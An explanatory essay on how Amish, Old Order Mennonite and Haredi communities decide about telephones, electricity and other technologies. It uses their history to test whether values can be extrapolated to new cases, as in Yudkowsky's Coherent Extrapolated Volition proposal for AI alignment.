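# How Amish, Mennonite and Haredi communities decide about new technologies, and what this shows about extrapolating values

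## Who these communities are and what value extrapolation means

The Old Order Amish, the Old Order Mennonites and Haredi (strictly Orthodox) Jews are religious communities that limit their members' contact with the surrounding culture, partly by limiting technology. Their core commitments are much older than the telephone, the car, the smartphone or the AI chatbot, so each generation has had to decide what those commitments require for new devices. Historians, anthropologists and the communities themselves have documented many of these decisions. The decisions bear on a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people would want, about whether an AI could work out what people's values imply in situations they have never considered. One claim in that debate is that the Amish already do this for themselves on a small scale.

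These decisions can look odd from outside. In *You hold the whole world in your hand*, a 2015 article about mobile phones in Amish churches, the historian Steven Nolt describes an Amish man in his forties who holds patents and runs a manufacturing shop full of state-of-the-art machining equipment. He has no mobile phone and doesn't want one for himself or his family. Phones with internet access worry him most. Yet a growing number of other Amish business owners, who faced the same customers, argued that a mobile phone was just a variation on the business landline, which most Amish communities had long allowed.

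His refusal may follow from what the Amish value. If so, someone who understood those values well enough could have predicted it before mobile phones existed, and an AI could reason from the same values. But something else may settle such cases, such as habit, the opinion of neighboring congregations, or a wish to stay visibly different from outsiders. An AI could then know everything the Amish believe and still fail to predict that he would refuse the phone.

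### The Amish and the Old Order Mennonites

The Amish and Mennonites both descend from the Anabaptists, radical reformers who began baptizing one another as adults in Zurich in 1525. This was a capital offense because infant baptism also conferred citizenship, which gave the state the power to tax and conscript. Religious and civil authorities killed thousands of Anabaptists, and the survivors began to separate from the world to stay alive. Many homes in the largest Old Order Mennonite group still keep a 1,200-page book of martyr stories, first compiled in 1660 (Kraybill and Hurd 2006, *Horse-and-Buggy Mennonites*). The Amish became a distinct body in 1693 under Jakob Ammann, and members of both groups settled in Pennsylvania in the eighteenth century.

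The Amish are now by far the larger population. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish people, including children, live in 33 US states and three Canadian provinces. The population doubles about every twenty years. Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from large families and from the 85 percent or more of Amish children who choose to join the church as young adults.

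Horse-and-buggy Old Order Mennonites number about 45,600, the total for the groups listed in Elizabethtown College's *Old Order Mennonites (Horse-and-Buggy)* (2026). More than half belong to the Groffdale Conference, whose members are commonly called Wenger Mennonites. The total leaves out some car-driving churches that also consider themselves Old Order (Amish America, *The Old Order Mennonite Population (Horse & Buggy)*, 2021).

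The "Old Order" label dates from a series of church splits between 1872 and 1901 that had little to do with machines. Conservatives objected to Sunday schools, revival meetings and worship in English. In 1889 a progressive building committee in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed a small pulpit, raised a few inches off the floor, in a new churchhouse. Two nights before the opening, three young members of a conservative family secretly replaced it with a plain preacher's table. Opponents thought the pulpit violated humility and equality. These churches were already applying their values to unfamiliar objects before any of their members owned a telephone.

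Elizabethtown College's *Communal Values* presents *Gelassenheit* as the most important Amish value. The German word roughly means yielding oneself to a higher authority. It includes self-surrender, contentment and a calm spirit, and its opposite is bold individualism. The Amish also value separation from the world and mutual dependence. Mutual dependence explains much of their unease about machines, since the main danger their churches see in technology, according to Nolt, is that it makes individuals self-reliant. Kraybill and Hurd list similar values for the Mennonites: submission, humility, nonconformity to the world, and nonresistance, which means refusing to use force, even through a lawsuit.

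Wenger Mennonites rarely use the word *Gelassenheit*. They talk about humility and warn against pride, and it is mostly scholars who group these attitudes under that one term. A value that broad might be compatible with many different decisions about phones.

### Haredi Jews

Haredi Judaism took shape in Europe in reaction to the legal emancipation of the Jews, the Jewish Enlightenment and the Reform movement of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Moses Sofer (1762–1839), the rabbi of Pressburg (today Bratislava), gave the resistance its slogan, "the new is forbidden by the Torah." The phrase originally referred to grain from the new harvest, and Sofer made a pun of it by applying it to modernity. Many Haredim are also Hasidic, meaning that they belong to groups that grew out of an eighteenth-century revival in Eastern Europe. Each group follows a hereditary leader, the rebbe.

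Staetsky (2024), in *A "Demographic Hybrid"*, estimates that there were 2.3 million Haredi Jews in the world in mid-2023, about 92 percent of them in Israel and the United States. Staetsky finds that surveys, school enrollments, community directories and census geography generally agree on the counts, even though the label "Haredi" is vague. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel*, report that Israel's Haredi population had reached about 1,452,350 by 2025, or 14.3 percent of the country.

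The first Haredi commitment is obedience to halakha, Jewish religious law, which covers food, work, marriage, prayer and what one may do on the Sabbath. Torah study is a close second, and it occupies a large part of the Haredi male population in Israel. In 2023, 169,366 men were studying there in yeshivas (for single men) and kollels (for married men), 83 percent more than a decade earlier. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support probably drove that rise, so it's a poor measure of devotion. Modesty, or *tsnius*, governs dress and conduct, and Munro's Durham University thesis begins its chapter on what it means to be a Haredi woman with this subject. Haredim are also committed to separation. Rose, who grew up among Hasidic yeshivas and later entered Israeli academia, writes that scholars and Haredim agree that the movement is chiefly set apart by its total rejection of modern values,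 norms and forms of inquiry.

### Selective use of technology

All three communities use some modern technologies and resist others. The Amish reject televisions, radios and personal computers outright, but Elizabethtown College's *Technology* lists gas grills, shop tools, camping equipment and some farm machinery as things they readily buy, and Amish mechanics build new machines to fit their churches' rules. Wenger Mennonites accept tractors but not cars, washing machines but not television, alarm clocks but not wristwatches, and (as of 2006) fax machines but not computers. Haredi Jews drive cars and use electricity at home. In the latest Israeli figures, 69 percent of them use the internet, up from 28 percent in 2008, though many of their rabbis have fought it.

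The rules also depend on where a device is used. Amish schools are the most restricted places, with little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes come next, because children grow up there and the Amish hold worship, weddings and funerals there. Rules are looser in the barn and the shop, and looser still on a distant building site, where a contractor may use power tools that the same church would forbid in a workshop beside the house. Nolt attributes this to the Amish caring less about a machine's efficiency than about its social effects. That explains much of the apparent inconsistency, including how a man can be comfortable with computer-age machining equipment but alarmed by a phone.

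### Values, rules and verdicts

A *core value* is a commitment the community treats as fixed. A *rule* applies a core value to a kind of object or conduct, and a *verdict* is a decision about a particular case.

For Amish limits on electricity, the core value is separation from the world. The rule, in most Amish groups, is that members may not draw power from public utility lines. The verdict is a church's decision in a particular case. If a shopkeeper wants to lease a building that already has electric lights, her church may well allow it, while still forbidding her to install the same lights at home.

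Each step needs an extra premise. Getting from separation to the rule requires the belief that the power line is a threat. The Amish believe this because grid power in every room leaves a household ready to plug in anything, so the decision to accept new devices has in effect already been made. With batteries or bottled gas, the church can first decide whether it wants a device and then arrange the power. Getting from the rule to the verdict requires a distinction between using a thing and owning it. Someone who rents or borrows gives up some control and remains dependent on others, which fits the concern about self-reliance. Neither premise follows from valuing separation alone. Groffdale Mennonites also value separation, and they have electricity at home.

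The Amish call their body of rules the *Ordnung*, German for "order." It is mostly unwritten and differs between congregations. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* describes it as the biblical principle of separation applied to matters such as clothing, media and technology. In a talk published as Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*, an Old Order Amishman from Lancaster County similarly described it as New Testament principles applied to daily life, and as the way his people decide which products would weaken or strengthen their common life. These descriptions are good evidence of how the Amish understand their rules, but weaker evidence of how any given rule came about, since people can sincerely describe a habit or a compromise as the application of a principle.

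Authority to decide lies in different places:

- **Amish:** the church district decides, a congregation of sixteen to twenty households by Nolt's account and 20 to 40 by Elizabethtown College's, in which every baptized man and woman has a vote.
- **Wenger Mennonites:** a conference of ordained leaders meets twice a year and sets common regulations for all the congregations.
- **Haredi Jews, on questions of law:** a rabbi with recognized expertise rules from texts and precedents, and under the principle of *da'as torah* ("Torah knowledge"), as My Jewish Learning explains it, Haredim seek such a rabbi's guidance on all matters of life.
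- **Hasidic groups:** the rebbe's word also directs the conduct of followers, including on matters the law leaves open.

### Value extrapolation

*Value extrapolation* means working out what a person's or group's values imply for cases they have not yet considered. The best-known proposal to build an AI around it is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which begins with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

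In a harder version of the example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and someone wants to know how he would design one. Giving him a single missing fact would not be enough. Fred would need years of learning, he would face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and different possible future Freds would give different answers. But some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI to destroy everything he cares about to make paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is. An Amish bishop of 1850, asked about smartphones, would be in roughly the same position as Fred.

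*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster," were more like the people we wish we were, and had "grown up farther together." The third condition excludes desires we would disown. If Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, his volition doesn't include the murder. The fourth is included because people form their views in company, so the AI should not model what each of us would conclude in isolation.

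The AI then acts only where the extrapolated wishes agree. This differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The original version also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Amish churches lean the same way, since Nolt writes that the burden of proof there always falls on change.

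Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can become unreliable, and all of them could arise for a church deciding about a new device. *Spread* is unpredictability in the outcome, as when congregations with identical values would accept or refuse the mobile phone depending on who spoke first at a meeting. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with a person who would not want a banana after getting one and would complain about not getting one. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. It ranges from answers they would readily agree with once they heard the explanation to answers they would find incomprehensible. Where spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop or ask its programmers rather than guess.

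Yudkowsky argues that giving an AI a list of good principles would leave out most of what people care about. In his simplified picture, everything a person cares about is a sum, U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + …, where x is a state of the world and each term stands for one of hundreds of human drives. A programmer who writes down ten principles captures, at best, rough copies of ten terms. The AI then disregards all the others, and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Short lists work between humans because the listener fills in the rest from a shared background. An *Ordnung* can stay unwritten for the same reason, but an AI can't be assumed to share that background. It will also meet situations that nobody imagined when the list was written, where it needs some way of getting from the principles to a verdict.

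The people who write a fixed list may also be wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an online reference site, imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence to pursue glorious deaths in battle. They would have needed a way to let their values improve without letting them change at random. Arbital counts a change as progress when it would come from learning new facts, weighing more arguments or understanding oneself better. Change in the values themselves that has no such source is *value drift*. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. An Amish district that accepts a phone it refused twenty years earlier may have learned something about phones, or it may care less about separation than it did.

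## The claim that the Amish already extrapolate their values, and how to test it

The comparison between CEV and the Amish comes from an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about very capable AI. One participant wrote that the Amish had done exactly what CEV proposes. By this account, they took the values they held in the eighteenth century, tried to find the minimal, essential values behind them, and used those to decide their position on electricity, the telephone, gasoline engines and the internet. The participant added that the Amish don't simply reject new things, but accept an eclectic selection of them for certain purposes.

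The participant meant this as a criticism. The group was arguing about whether an AI that extrapolates our present values would let humanity grow up, and the Amish served as an example of people who hadn't. Someone who admires the Amish could still accept the factual part of the claim, which comes to three premises:

1. The Amish identified the essential values behind their way of life.
2. They have kept those values fixed.
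3. They derive their verdicts on new devices from those values.

*Gelassenheit* is largely the scholars' label, which gives some reason to doubt the first premise. If scholars arrived at it by studying the rules, it's not surprising that the rules seem to follow from it.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite describe CEV. Reducing a culture to a few essential values and deriving everything else from them is closer to the short list of principles that Yudkowsky warned against. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* names reflective equilibrium, an idea from the philosophers John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, as one of the closest academic ancestors of his theory. In reflective equilibrium, a person goes back and forth between general principles and judgments about particular cases, revising whichever seems less secure, so the principles can change too. A community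 that held its values fixed and revised only its verdicts would be doing something narrower than reflective equilibrium.

The narrower activity still matters for AI alignment. Any form of value extrapolation has to use values to judge new cases, and according to the third premise, a few hundred thousand people have been doing this for generations.

### Objections and replies

Another participant objected that the comparison leaves out the "if we were smarter" part of CEV, which the Amish can't supply because they are human. Amish churches can still make some of the improvements that Arbital counts as progress. A church that has watched its neighbors use mobile phones for ten years knows more about phones than a church deciding in the first year. But its members still can't consider every argument or see their own motives clearly.

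So we can only learn about modest extrapolations from the Amish record, and we can learn more from success than from failure. If ordinary people can reliably reach verdicts from their values, those values must contain enough to settle the cases. If they can't, the values may be too vague, or the people may have made mistakes that a more capable reasoner would avoid.

The participant who had raised the Amish replied that intelligence was irrelevant. Parents who let their children grow up accept that the children will have other values, the participant argued, whereas CEV is like brainwashing your children to stay as close to your own values as possible. Other participants answered that if people value their children's freedom to choose, CEV will include that freedom. The first participant had expected this answer and rejected it, arguing that how much freedom the next generation gets is a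 setting that affects how well the system works, whatever its values are. On this account, people give their children freedom because centuries of experience show that the alternative turns out badly.

A defender answered that the critic was wrong about who is left without freedom. CEV leaves the AI no freedom in its goals, which is different from leaving the next generation none. In the critic's analogy, though, the child stands for the AI. The defender saw no moral problem with denying the AI this freedom, since it wouldn't be a person with a claim to its own values.

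It is hard to say who won this exchange, partly because the two sides used the analogy differently. Yudkowsky did want to leave people room.

In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that CEV should choose a small set of background rules that people can learn and understand, rather than optimize every detail of their lives. But he deliberately left such features out of the starting design, trusting that people's extrapolated wishes would include them. The next generation's freedom would then depend on whether people turn out to value it, which is what the critic disliked.

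Amish children choose as young adults whether to join the church, so the Amish are a poor example of a system with no freedom. Most do join, which counts against the critic's view that passing on values always turns out badly. The Amish also complicate the second premise, because those who want a different life can leave, and so the church's values could stay steady even if the values of the people born into it changed.

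### Amistics, a separate proposal

Other writers hold the Amish up as a model. The New Atlantis' *Why We Need Amistics for AI* takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's 2015 novel *Seveneves*, where it means the choices a culture makes about which technologies to live with. In the novel, all cultures make such choices, often without noticing. The essay praises the Amish for choosing consciously and argues that Americans should approach generative AI the same way, by working out how they want to live and then asking which technologies would help. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* draws a similar lesson from the Amish refusal to own cars, which gives up easy travel for a close local community.

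This is advice about procedure, and it could be good advice whatever explains the verdicts. A church that bargains its way to a compromise over phones has still thought about them before everyone owns one. And even if Amish verdicts do follow from Amish values, the procedure may not work in a country whose citizens share no *Ordnung*.

Amistics conflicts with CEV in one respect, because CEV extrapolates the values of all humanity at once and The New Atlantis distrusts attempts to speak for everybody. Its main example of such an attempt is an experiment by Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute. A chatbot interviewed 500 people about how ChatGPT should answer contentious moral questions and condensed their answers into short descriptions of values. Participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and 89 percent of them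 agreed that the process had treated their preferred value fairly, even if that value hadn't come out as the wisest. The New Atlantis calls the experiment a genuine advance, but worries that a process meant to elicit people's values might shape them, since whoever frames the options has a great deal of power.

### What CEV does when wishes disagree

Amish churches with much the same values have reached different verdicts on the same devices. CEV doesn't need people to agree about everything, so these differences don't show that it can't work.

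When people asked Yudkowsky how the process forces individual wishes to cohere, he answered that it "doesn't force anything." One possible result is that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. Where the future depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, CEV should leave the options open and wait. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone, after extrapolation, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then keep people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. Similarly, if extrapolated Amish wishes agreed on protecting family life but disagreed about allowing a telephone in the barn, an AI following CEV would protect family life and let the churches decide about the telephone.

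Extrapolation should also remove some disagreements. Yudkowsky lists several sources of disagreement it might remove, including different guesses about simple facts, poor solutions to problems, and impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. Two churches might split because only one expects the telephone to replace visiting. If both knew how telephones affect visiting, they might agree. Cases where the churches agree on the facts but still reach different verdicts are harder.

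CEV can absorb some disagreement but not an unlimited amount, which makes it easier to test. If the extrapolated wishes don't cohere anywhere, Arbital advises suspecting the method of extrapolating and rethinking it. It also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky would try a few variations in how far to extrapolate and in what order to ask the questions, and would accept failure if none worked.

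Disagreement therefore weakens the claim about the Amish more than it weakens CEV. The third premise is that the verdicts come from the values. If two churches share the same values and understand a device equally well, but one accepts it and the other rejects it, something other than those values must be determining the verdicts.

### Three rival explanations

Wetmore (2007), in *Amish Technology*, gives a scholarly version of the view that their values determine which technologies the Amish accept. According to Wetmore, the Amish require every technology they use to reinforce their tradition, culture and religion, so they choose the ones they think will best promote humility, equality and simplicity. They rejected the car because of its speed, its glamour and the scope it gives for personal expression. A summary of Wetmore's article on the website Peaceful Societies adds that the Amish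 see a danger in inverters, which turn battery power into household current, because the same current could run a television or a computer.

These are plausible reasons, and the Amish themselves give similar ones. But three other processes could produce many of the same rules.

A group may choose a rule for **boundary marking**, because it keeps members visibly distinct. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, models religion as a club whose members each benefit when the others take part more fully. People who enjoy the benefits but contribute little make the club worse for everyone. Strange and burdensome rules keep such people out and make outside activities less attractive to those who stay. Rational members may therefore be better off with prohibitions that look pointless.

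Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* illustrates the model with a biker club that makes its members wear dung-caked jackets. If the only alternative to club life is working as a bank teller, the jacket is enough to keep members from taking that job. If they can also work from home as telemarketers, the club has to demand something more drastic, such as a pierced tongue. If Amish or Haredi rules work like this, they should get stricter when the outside world becomes more tempting or easier to reach.

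This explanation is harder to distinguish from the value-led one than it looks, because separation from the world is a core value. A church that refuses a device because outsiders use it may be applying that value faithfully. The two explanations differ in what information the verdict depends on. The effects of phones matter if a church refuses them because they interrupt family meals, but if it refuses them because everyone in town carries one, the verdict depends mainly on the town's habits and could change when they do.

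On the **bargaining** view, a community's verdict on a device is a compromise between what it values and what it would lose by refusing the device. *A Critical Appraisal of Amish Studies' De Facto Paradigm, "Negotiating with Modernity"* (2019) identifies this kind of negotiation as the main framework in Amish research over the previous three decades, and criticizes it.

The communication scholar Heidi Campbell has developed a general account of how Christian, Jewish and Muslim communities decide about new technologies. A researcher using it looks first at a community's history and tradition, then at its core beliefs, then at the negotiation over a particular technology, and finally at how the community talks about the result. In the negotiation, a community may accept the technology for certain uses, resist some aspects of it, or have it redesigned. The black-box phone is an Amish example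 of redesign. The MIT Press Reader's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes it as a phone shared by a work crew, with no texting or internet, whose calls everyone nearby can hear.

Campbell gives values a large role, so this account conflicts less with the extrapolation claim than a purely economic one would. But if a community explains its decision after negotiating it, as in the last part of the framework, the explanation will probably mention humility or separation even when the loss of customers decided the matter.

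**Precedent.** A community may also decide a new case the way it decided the most similar old one. In a review for *Christian Scholar's Review* of Campbell's book *When Religion Meets New Media*, Quentin Schultze doubts that religious groups create as much new meaning as Campbell suggests. He thinks the book's case studies show communities applying "age-old discourse" to new situations. In halakha, reasoning from precedent is the official method. The Amish business owners who called the mobile phone a variation on the landline reasoned similarly.

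Following precedent can carry values forward if the earlier decisions applied them well, but it can also preserve the effects of chance circumstances. Suppose a church first allowed business landlines because one persuasive shop owner was about to lose his trade. A later church that allows mobile phones by analogy builds on that concession, though it may not know why it was made.

All of these influences can affect a single decision. The Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish* describes how Amish carpenters adopted air-powered sanders. The Amish wanted members to work close to home, because jobs with outside employers take them away from their community and its religious holidays. As carpentry industrialized, Amish shops couldn't compete, so the Amish slowly began to introduce automatic hand tools. They designed and built their own sanders, which kept them identifiably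 different from their neighbors. Concern for community, economic pressure and boundary marking could each explain this choice, so the case can't show which mattered most. Cases where these explanations predict different decisions are more useful.

### Four tests

Each of the following questions should get a different answer depending on what produced the verdicts.

| Test | Derived from values | Boundary marking | Bargaining | Precedent |
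|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could someone who knew only the values predict the verdict? | Usually | Only by also knowing what outsiders and rival groups use | Only by also knowing what refusal would cost | Only by also knowing the earlier verdicts |
| Do independent groups converge? | Yes, if they share values and face the same facts | They all differ from outsiders, and rival groups differ from each other | Where their economic circumstances are alike | Where their earlier verdicts are alike |
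| Do members still endorse the verdict later? | Yes, including after they see its effects | While it still sets them apart | Until the costs change | Yes, though often because the rule is old |
| Do the values survive the decision unchanged? | Yes | Separation does, while other values may shift | They may weaken with repeated concessions | The wording does, though its meaning may shift to fit the verdicts |

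Predicting from "only the values" still requires knowing about the device, since nobody could judge a telephone without knowing what it does. The imagined predictor knows the community's values, how the device works and how it affects its users, but not what the neighbors have decided, what the community would lose by refusing, or how it ruled on earlier devices.

Hindsight is the main danger here, because a value as broad as *Gelassenheit* can seem to support almost any decision once you know what it was. You could explain a ban on business phones as protecting members from self-reliance, or explain permission as keeping fathers working near their children. To be convincing, a prediction has to be made before the decision, or by someone who doesn't know the outcome.

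Agreement between churches is weak evidence for the value-led account if one of them copied the other. It counts for more when they decided separately, and more still when their incomes and histories differ, because bargaining and precedent would then lead them to different verdicts. Disagreement doesn't always count against the account, because two churches may share their values but hold different beliefs about what a device will do, in which case the account also predicts different verdicts.

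The **later endorsement** test comes from Yudkowsky's remarks about helping a friend. He thinks that in everyday life we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to avoid acting in people's name in ways they will predictably regret. So people should still endorse a good extrapolation after they hear the reasons and live with the results.

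However, the people available to ask are the ones who stayed. Members who came to regret a rule may have left for a more permissive church, and people also get used to what they have. The most informative answers would come from members who can describe what they give up by following a rule, had a real chance to change it, and kept it anyway.

The claim about the Amish is stricter than CEV about changes in values, because its second premise is that the values stayed fixed. The test therefore has to record whether the values changed and, if so, whether the change was value drift.

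A thought experiment in Arbital's account of extrapolated volition shows why this test is needed alongside later endorsement. A pill that made you think murder is right wouldn't make murder right, so your approval afterward is no argument for taking it. A technology could have a somewhat similar effect. Suppose a church accepts mobile phones, its members gradually stop caring about visiting one another, and twenty years later they're all glad they have phones. The decision would pass the test of later endorsement, even though the church might have been horrified had it foreseen the result when it decided.

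## Historical records: telephones, electricity, cars and tractors

In the early twentieth century, the Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, decided against home telephones, electric power, cars, and tractors for fieldwork. These decisions still shape Amish life. The early explanations that the Amish and their observers gave for them often differ from the later ones.

Much of the evidence comes from two researchers. Diane Zimmerman Umble, a communication scholar, wrote *Holding the Line* (1996), a detailed history of the telephone dispute. Her shorter account, *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (2003), draws on two local newspapers, telephone company records, a Mennonite bishop's papers and interviews with Old Order people who asked her not to name them. The other researcher, Kollmorgen, worked for the US Department of Agriculture and wrote *The Old Order Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania*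 (1942). He and his sister, who both spoke High German, lived in the community for four months in 1940, when people old enough to remember the decisions were still alive.

### The telephone

Bell opened its Lancaster service in 1879, but telephones spread through the countryside only after the company's key patents expired in 1893. Promoters founded fourteen telephone companies in the county between 1898 and 1912, by Umble's count. Some farmers built their own lines, connecting four to six neighbors on a party line, a shared wire on which any of them could listen to the others' calls. Company lines reached the Amish settlement by 1900.

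Telephone companies promised access to market prices, quick help in emergencies and, in one advertisement, "a social distinction in the country." Another advertisement told readers that to be modern was to have a Bell telephone. For people who tried to avoid pride and the modern world, these appeals to status and modernity were more like reasons to refuse. A tract that circulated in the region described the telephone as handy for learning everything quickly, but called such knowledge worldly and the telephone "a sinful network."

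Some Amish families installed telephones anyway. Decisions normally began this way. Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who has written widely on the Amish, told WKNO FM (2013) that members try new technologies first and leaders then decide whether they are acceptable.

*Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, quotes one of the few written accounts of what happened next, by an Old Order man. A couple of women were talking on the telephone about another woman, who had taken her own receiver off the hook and heard them. The quarrel came before the church. The bishops and ministers concluded that if people were going to use telephones that way, "we would better not have them." Some members gave theirs up and others refused. Nolt, who relies on Umble here, dates the collective disconnection to 1910.

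This is fairly good evidence that values guided the decision. The Amish had lived with telephones for some years and had seen one damage the harmony of the church. But their neighbors had noticed the same problem. In the summer of 1906 a village newspaper published complaints about people who listened in on party lines, and telephone directories often printed rules of conduct. The quarrel alone doesn't explain the ban, because the Amish could have made a rule against eavesdropping instead. According to Invention & Technology, the leaders also objected that the telephone wasn't a necessity, brought members into contact with outsiders, and encouraged individualism and pride.

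Nolt gives a more abstract reason. He writes that the church decided telephones take communication out of context, because callers lose the body language, dress and silences of an in-person conversation. The ministers may well have felt this, but the explanation differs from the Old Order man's account and sounds more like a modern communication scholar than a farmer in 1910.

The ban never covered all use. Families put up shared telephone booths at the ends of farm lanes or along fence rows, and Kollmorgen found many public telephone stations in the community in 1940. He also heard about members who tested the limits. One reportedly kept a telephone in an outdoor toilet near his feed mill until the church disciplined him. A quarry owner had one in a shack near his office, listed under a helper's name. Changing the listing to the owner's name caused a serious disciplinary problem, but the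 church hadn't excommunicated him.

Businesspeople gradually moved their telephones closer to their shops. The historical society LancasterHistory attributes the community telephones to business demands. By 2007, some bishops had let members install telephones at work (Peaceful Societies, 2007). *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) summarizes Umble's finding that, over the century, the Amish came to see the telephone less as a threat and more as a necessary tool for business and for reaching doctors, friends and family.

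The church did not repeal the 1910 decision, and it still resists the telephone most in the home. Bargaining seems to explain how close to the house the church allowed telephones, but not why it resisted them most inside the house, since a telephone in the kitchen would have been even more convenient. The Amish concern for family life explains that resistance.

### The Mennonite ruling of 1907

The Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County had access to the same telephone companies, and one church member sat on the board of a company founded in 1902. Their bishop, Jonas Martin, preached against owning telephones. In August 1905 he ruled that members should not own telephone company stock, but he didn't order them to give up their telephones.

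Two years later he formally gave way. The oldest deacon in his district, who was also the most conservative, had begged him not to let the church divide. The ruling allowed telephones for lay members but not for clergy. Leaders elsewhere decided for themselves. Those in Ontario limited telephones to businesses, while the churches in Ohio and Indiana went through a major split. John Weaver, an elderly minister in Indiana, had tried to prevent it by writing to another bishop that discord in the church offended God much more than the telephone did.

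The deacon's plea is the most informative part of this case. As far as anyone knows, his opinion of telephones hadn't improved, but he thought a split would be worse. Separation from the world and church unity were both core values, and here they conflicted. Unlike the Amish leaders nearby, Martin was unwilling to lose members.

Someone who knew the values of both churches could have predicted that they would worry about telephones. Predicting their decisions would also have required knowing how each church ranked unity against separation and how many members were ready to leave. The ranking might count as part of a group's values, but the number of members ready to leave does not, and under the bargaining explanation, decisions depend on facts like that number.

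### The division of 1910

Popular accounts disagree about when the Amish split over these matters. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline* puts the split in 1910, Kollmorgen puts it "shortly after 1900," and the bookseller Woodslane's description of *Holding the Line* dates the home telephone ban to 1909 or earlier.

Treating the split as a process makes the dates easier to reconcile. The dissenters held their first separate service on September 29, 1909, without an ordained minister. The formal break began on February 27, 1910, when they brought in bishops from outside the community to ordain ministers. The telephone dispute peaked in the same two years. About 85 people from 35 families left, roughly a fifth of the Old Order members in the county, which implies that the church had only about 425 members before the split.

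Invention & Technology calls the people who left in 1910 by their later name, Beachy Amish, although Moses Beachy had nothing to do with their leaving. He was the bishop of a congregation in Somerset County, in western Pennsylvania, that split in 1927, when about half its members, the stricter half, left. According to GAMEO's *Beachy, Moses M. (1874-1946)*, an entry in an online Mennonite encyclopedia, those who stayed with Beachy approved cars, electricity and telephones within two years. Beachy and the bishop of the Lancaster dissenters began exchanging visits in 1929, and the Lancaster group eventually took on the Beachy name.

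The cause of the split is harder to establish than the date. Old Order Amish remember the telephone as a principal issue. The Beachy Amish say they left mainly because they were unwilling to practice shunning, the social avoidance of people under church discipline. Kollmorgen heard a third account in 1940, which doesn't mention a telephone. A bishop owned a flour mill, and his son, who traveled as its salesman, began wearing a coat with outside pockets and cutting his hair rather short. Some members wanted the son disciplined, the father failed to cooperate, and the quarrel led to a separate church.

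Shunning was probably the main cause of the split. The new church at first looked and lived much like the old one, accepted telephones and electricity gradually, and did not allow cars until 1928. People who had left mainly to use modern devices would have adopted them faster. The salesman's story also fits, since it concerns how strictly a church should discipline its members. Even the Old Order man who described the gossip calls the telephone only one of the issues. Within a generation, the two sides explained the split differently, and the Old Order explanation gave more weight to the telephone, which by then was a difference between them.

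The split may also have hardened the rules. MAP Ministry's *History of the Amish (Part 10)*, based mainly on Nolt's history, reports that the Old Order churches had reached no complete consensus on new devices before 1910, and that the dissenters' eagerness for change led the majority to write prohibitions more firmly into the *Ordnung*. If so, the majority was partly deciding how to differ from its former members, a form of boundary marking against a rival Amish church instead of the outside world.

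### Electricity

The Old Order Amish began to ban connections to the electrical grid in 1920, and the ban spread over the next ten years, according to *Glimpse of Yesteryear* (2014), a column in the Ohio newspaper Geauga Maple Leaf. Members continued to use batteries.

Historical explanations for the majority's refusal of electricity have little to do with its effects on households. The group that left in 1910 had accepted electricity, which gave the majority a reason to refuse it. Accounts also mention a strict bishop's influence. Neither factor could have been predicted from Amish values alone.

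The reason usually given today is that an unlimited supply of power makes accepting new devices inevitable. Nolt presents this as the Amish view, but his note to the passage cites no Amish source from the time of the decision, only Nicholas Carr's *The Big Switch*, a 2008 book about electric utilities and computing.

Kollmorgen's chronology makes it unlikely that the Amish of Lancaster County reached this principle from experience and then banned the grid. He writes that the church prohibited electric lights and motors when rural power lines were unknown and the prospect of power on farms seemed remote. There would have been few wired Amish farmhouses to learn from, and church members gave up very little by refusing something nobody could get. The technology writer Kevin Kelly gives a different account on his blog, The Technium, in which the Amish noticed that homes wired to a generator in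 town became more tied to the town's concerns, so they gave up the wires.

The rule that Kollmorgen found in 1940 doesn't match the principle very well, though the Amish might still have foreseen the problem. Members could use flashlights and electric lights on their buggies, and some were adopting battery-powered fences. Electric motors were forbidden. A few farmers had connected light sockets to batteries in hidden places, and the church didn't really approve. If the danger was an unlimited supply of power, a bulb on a battery should have been harmless. The rule seems to have been aimed at electric lights and motors, whatever powered them.

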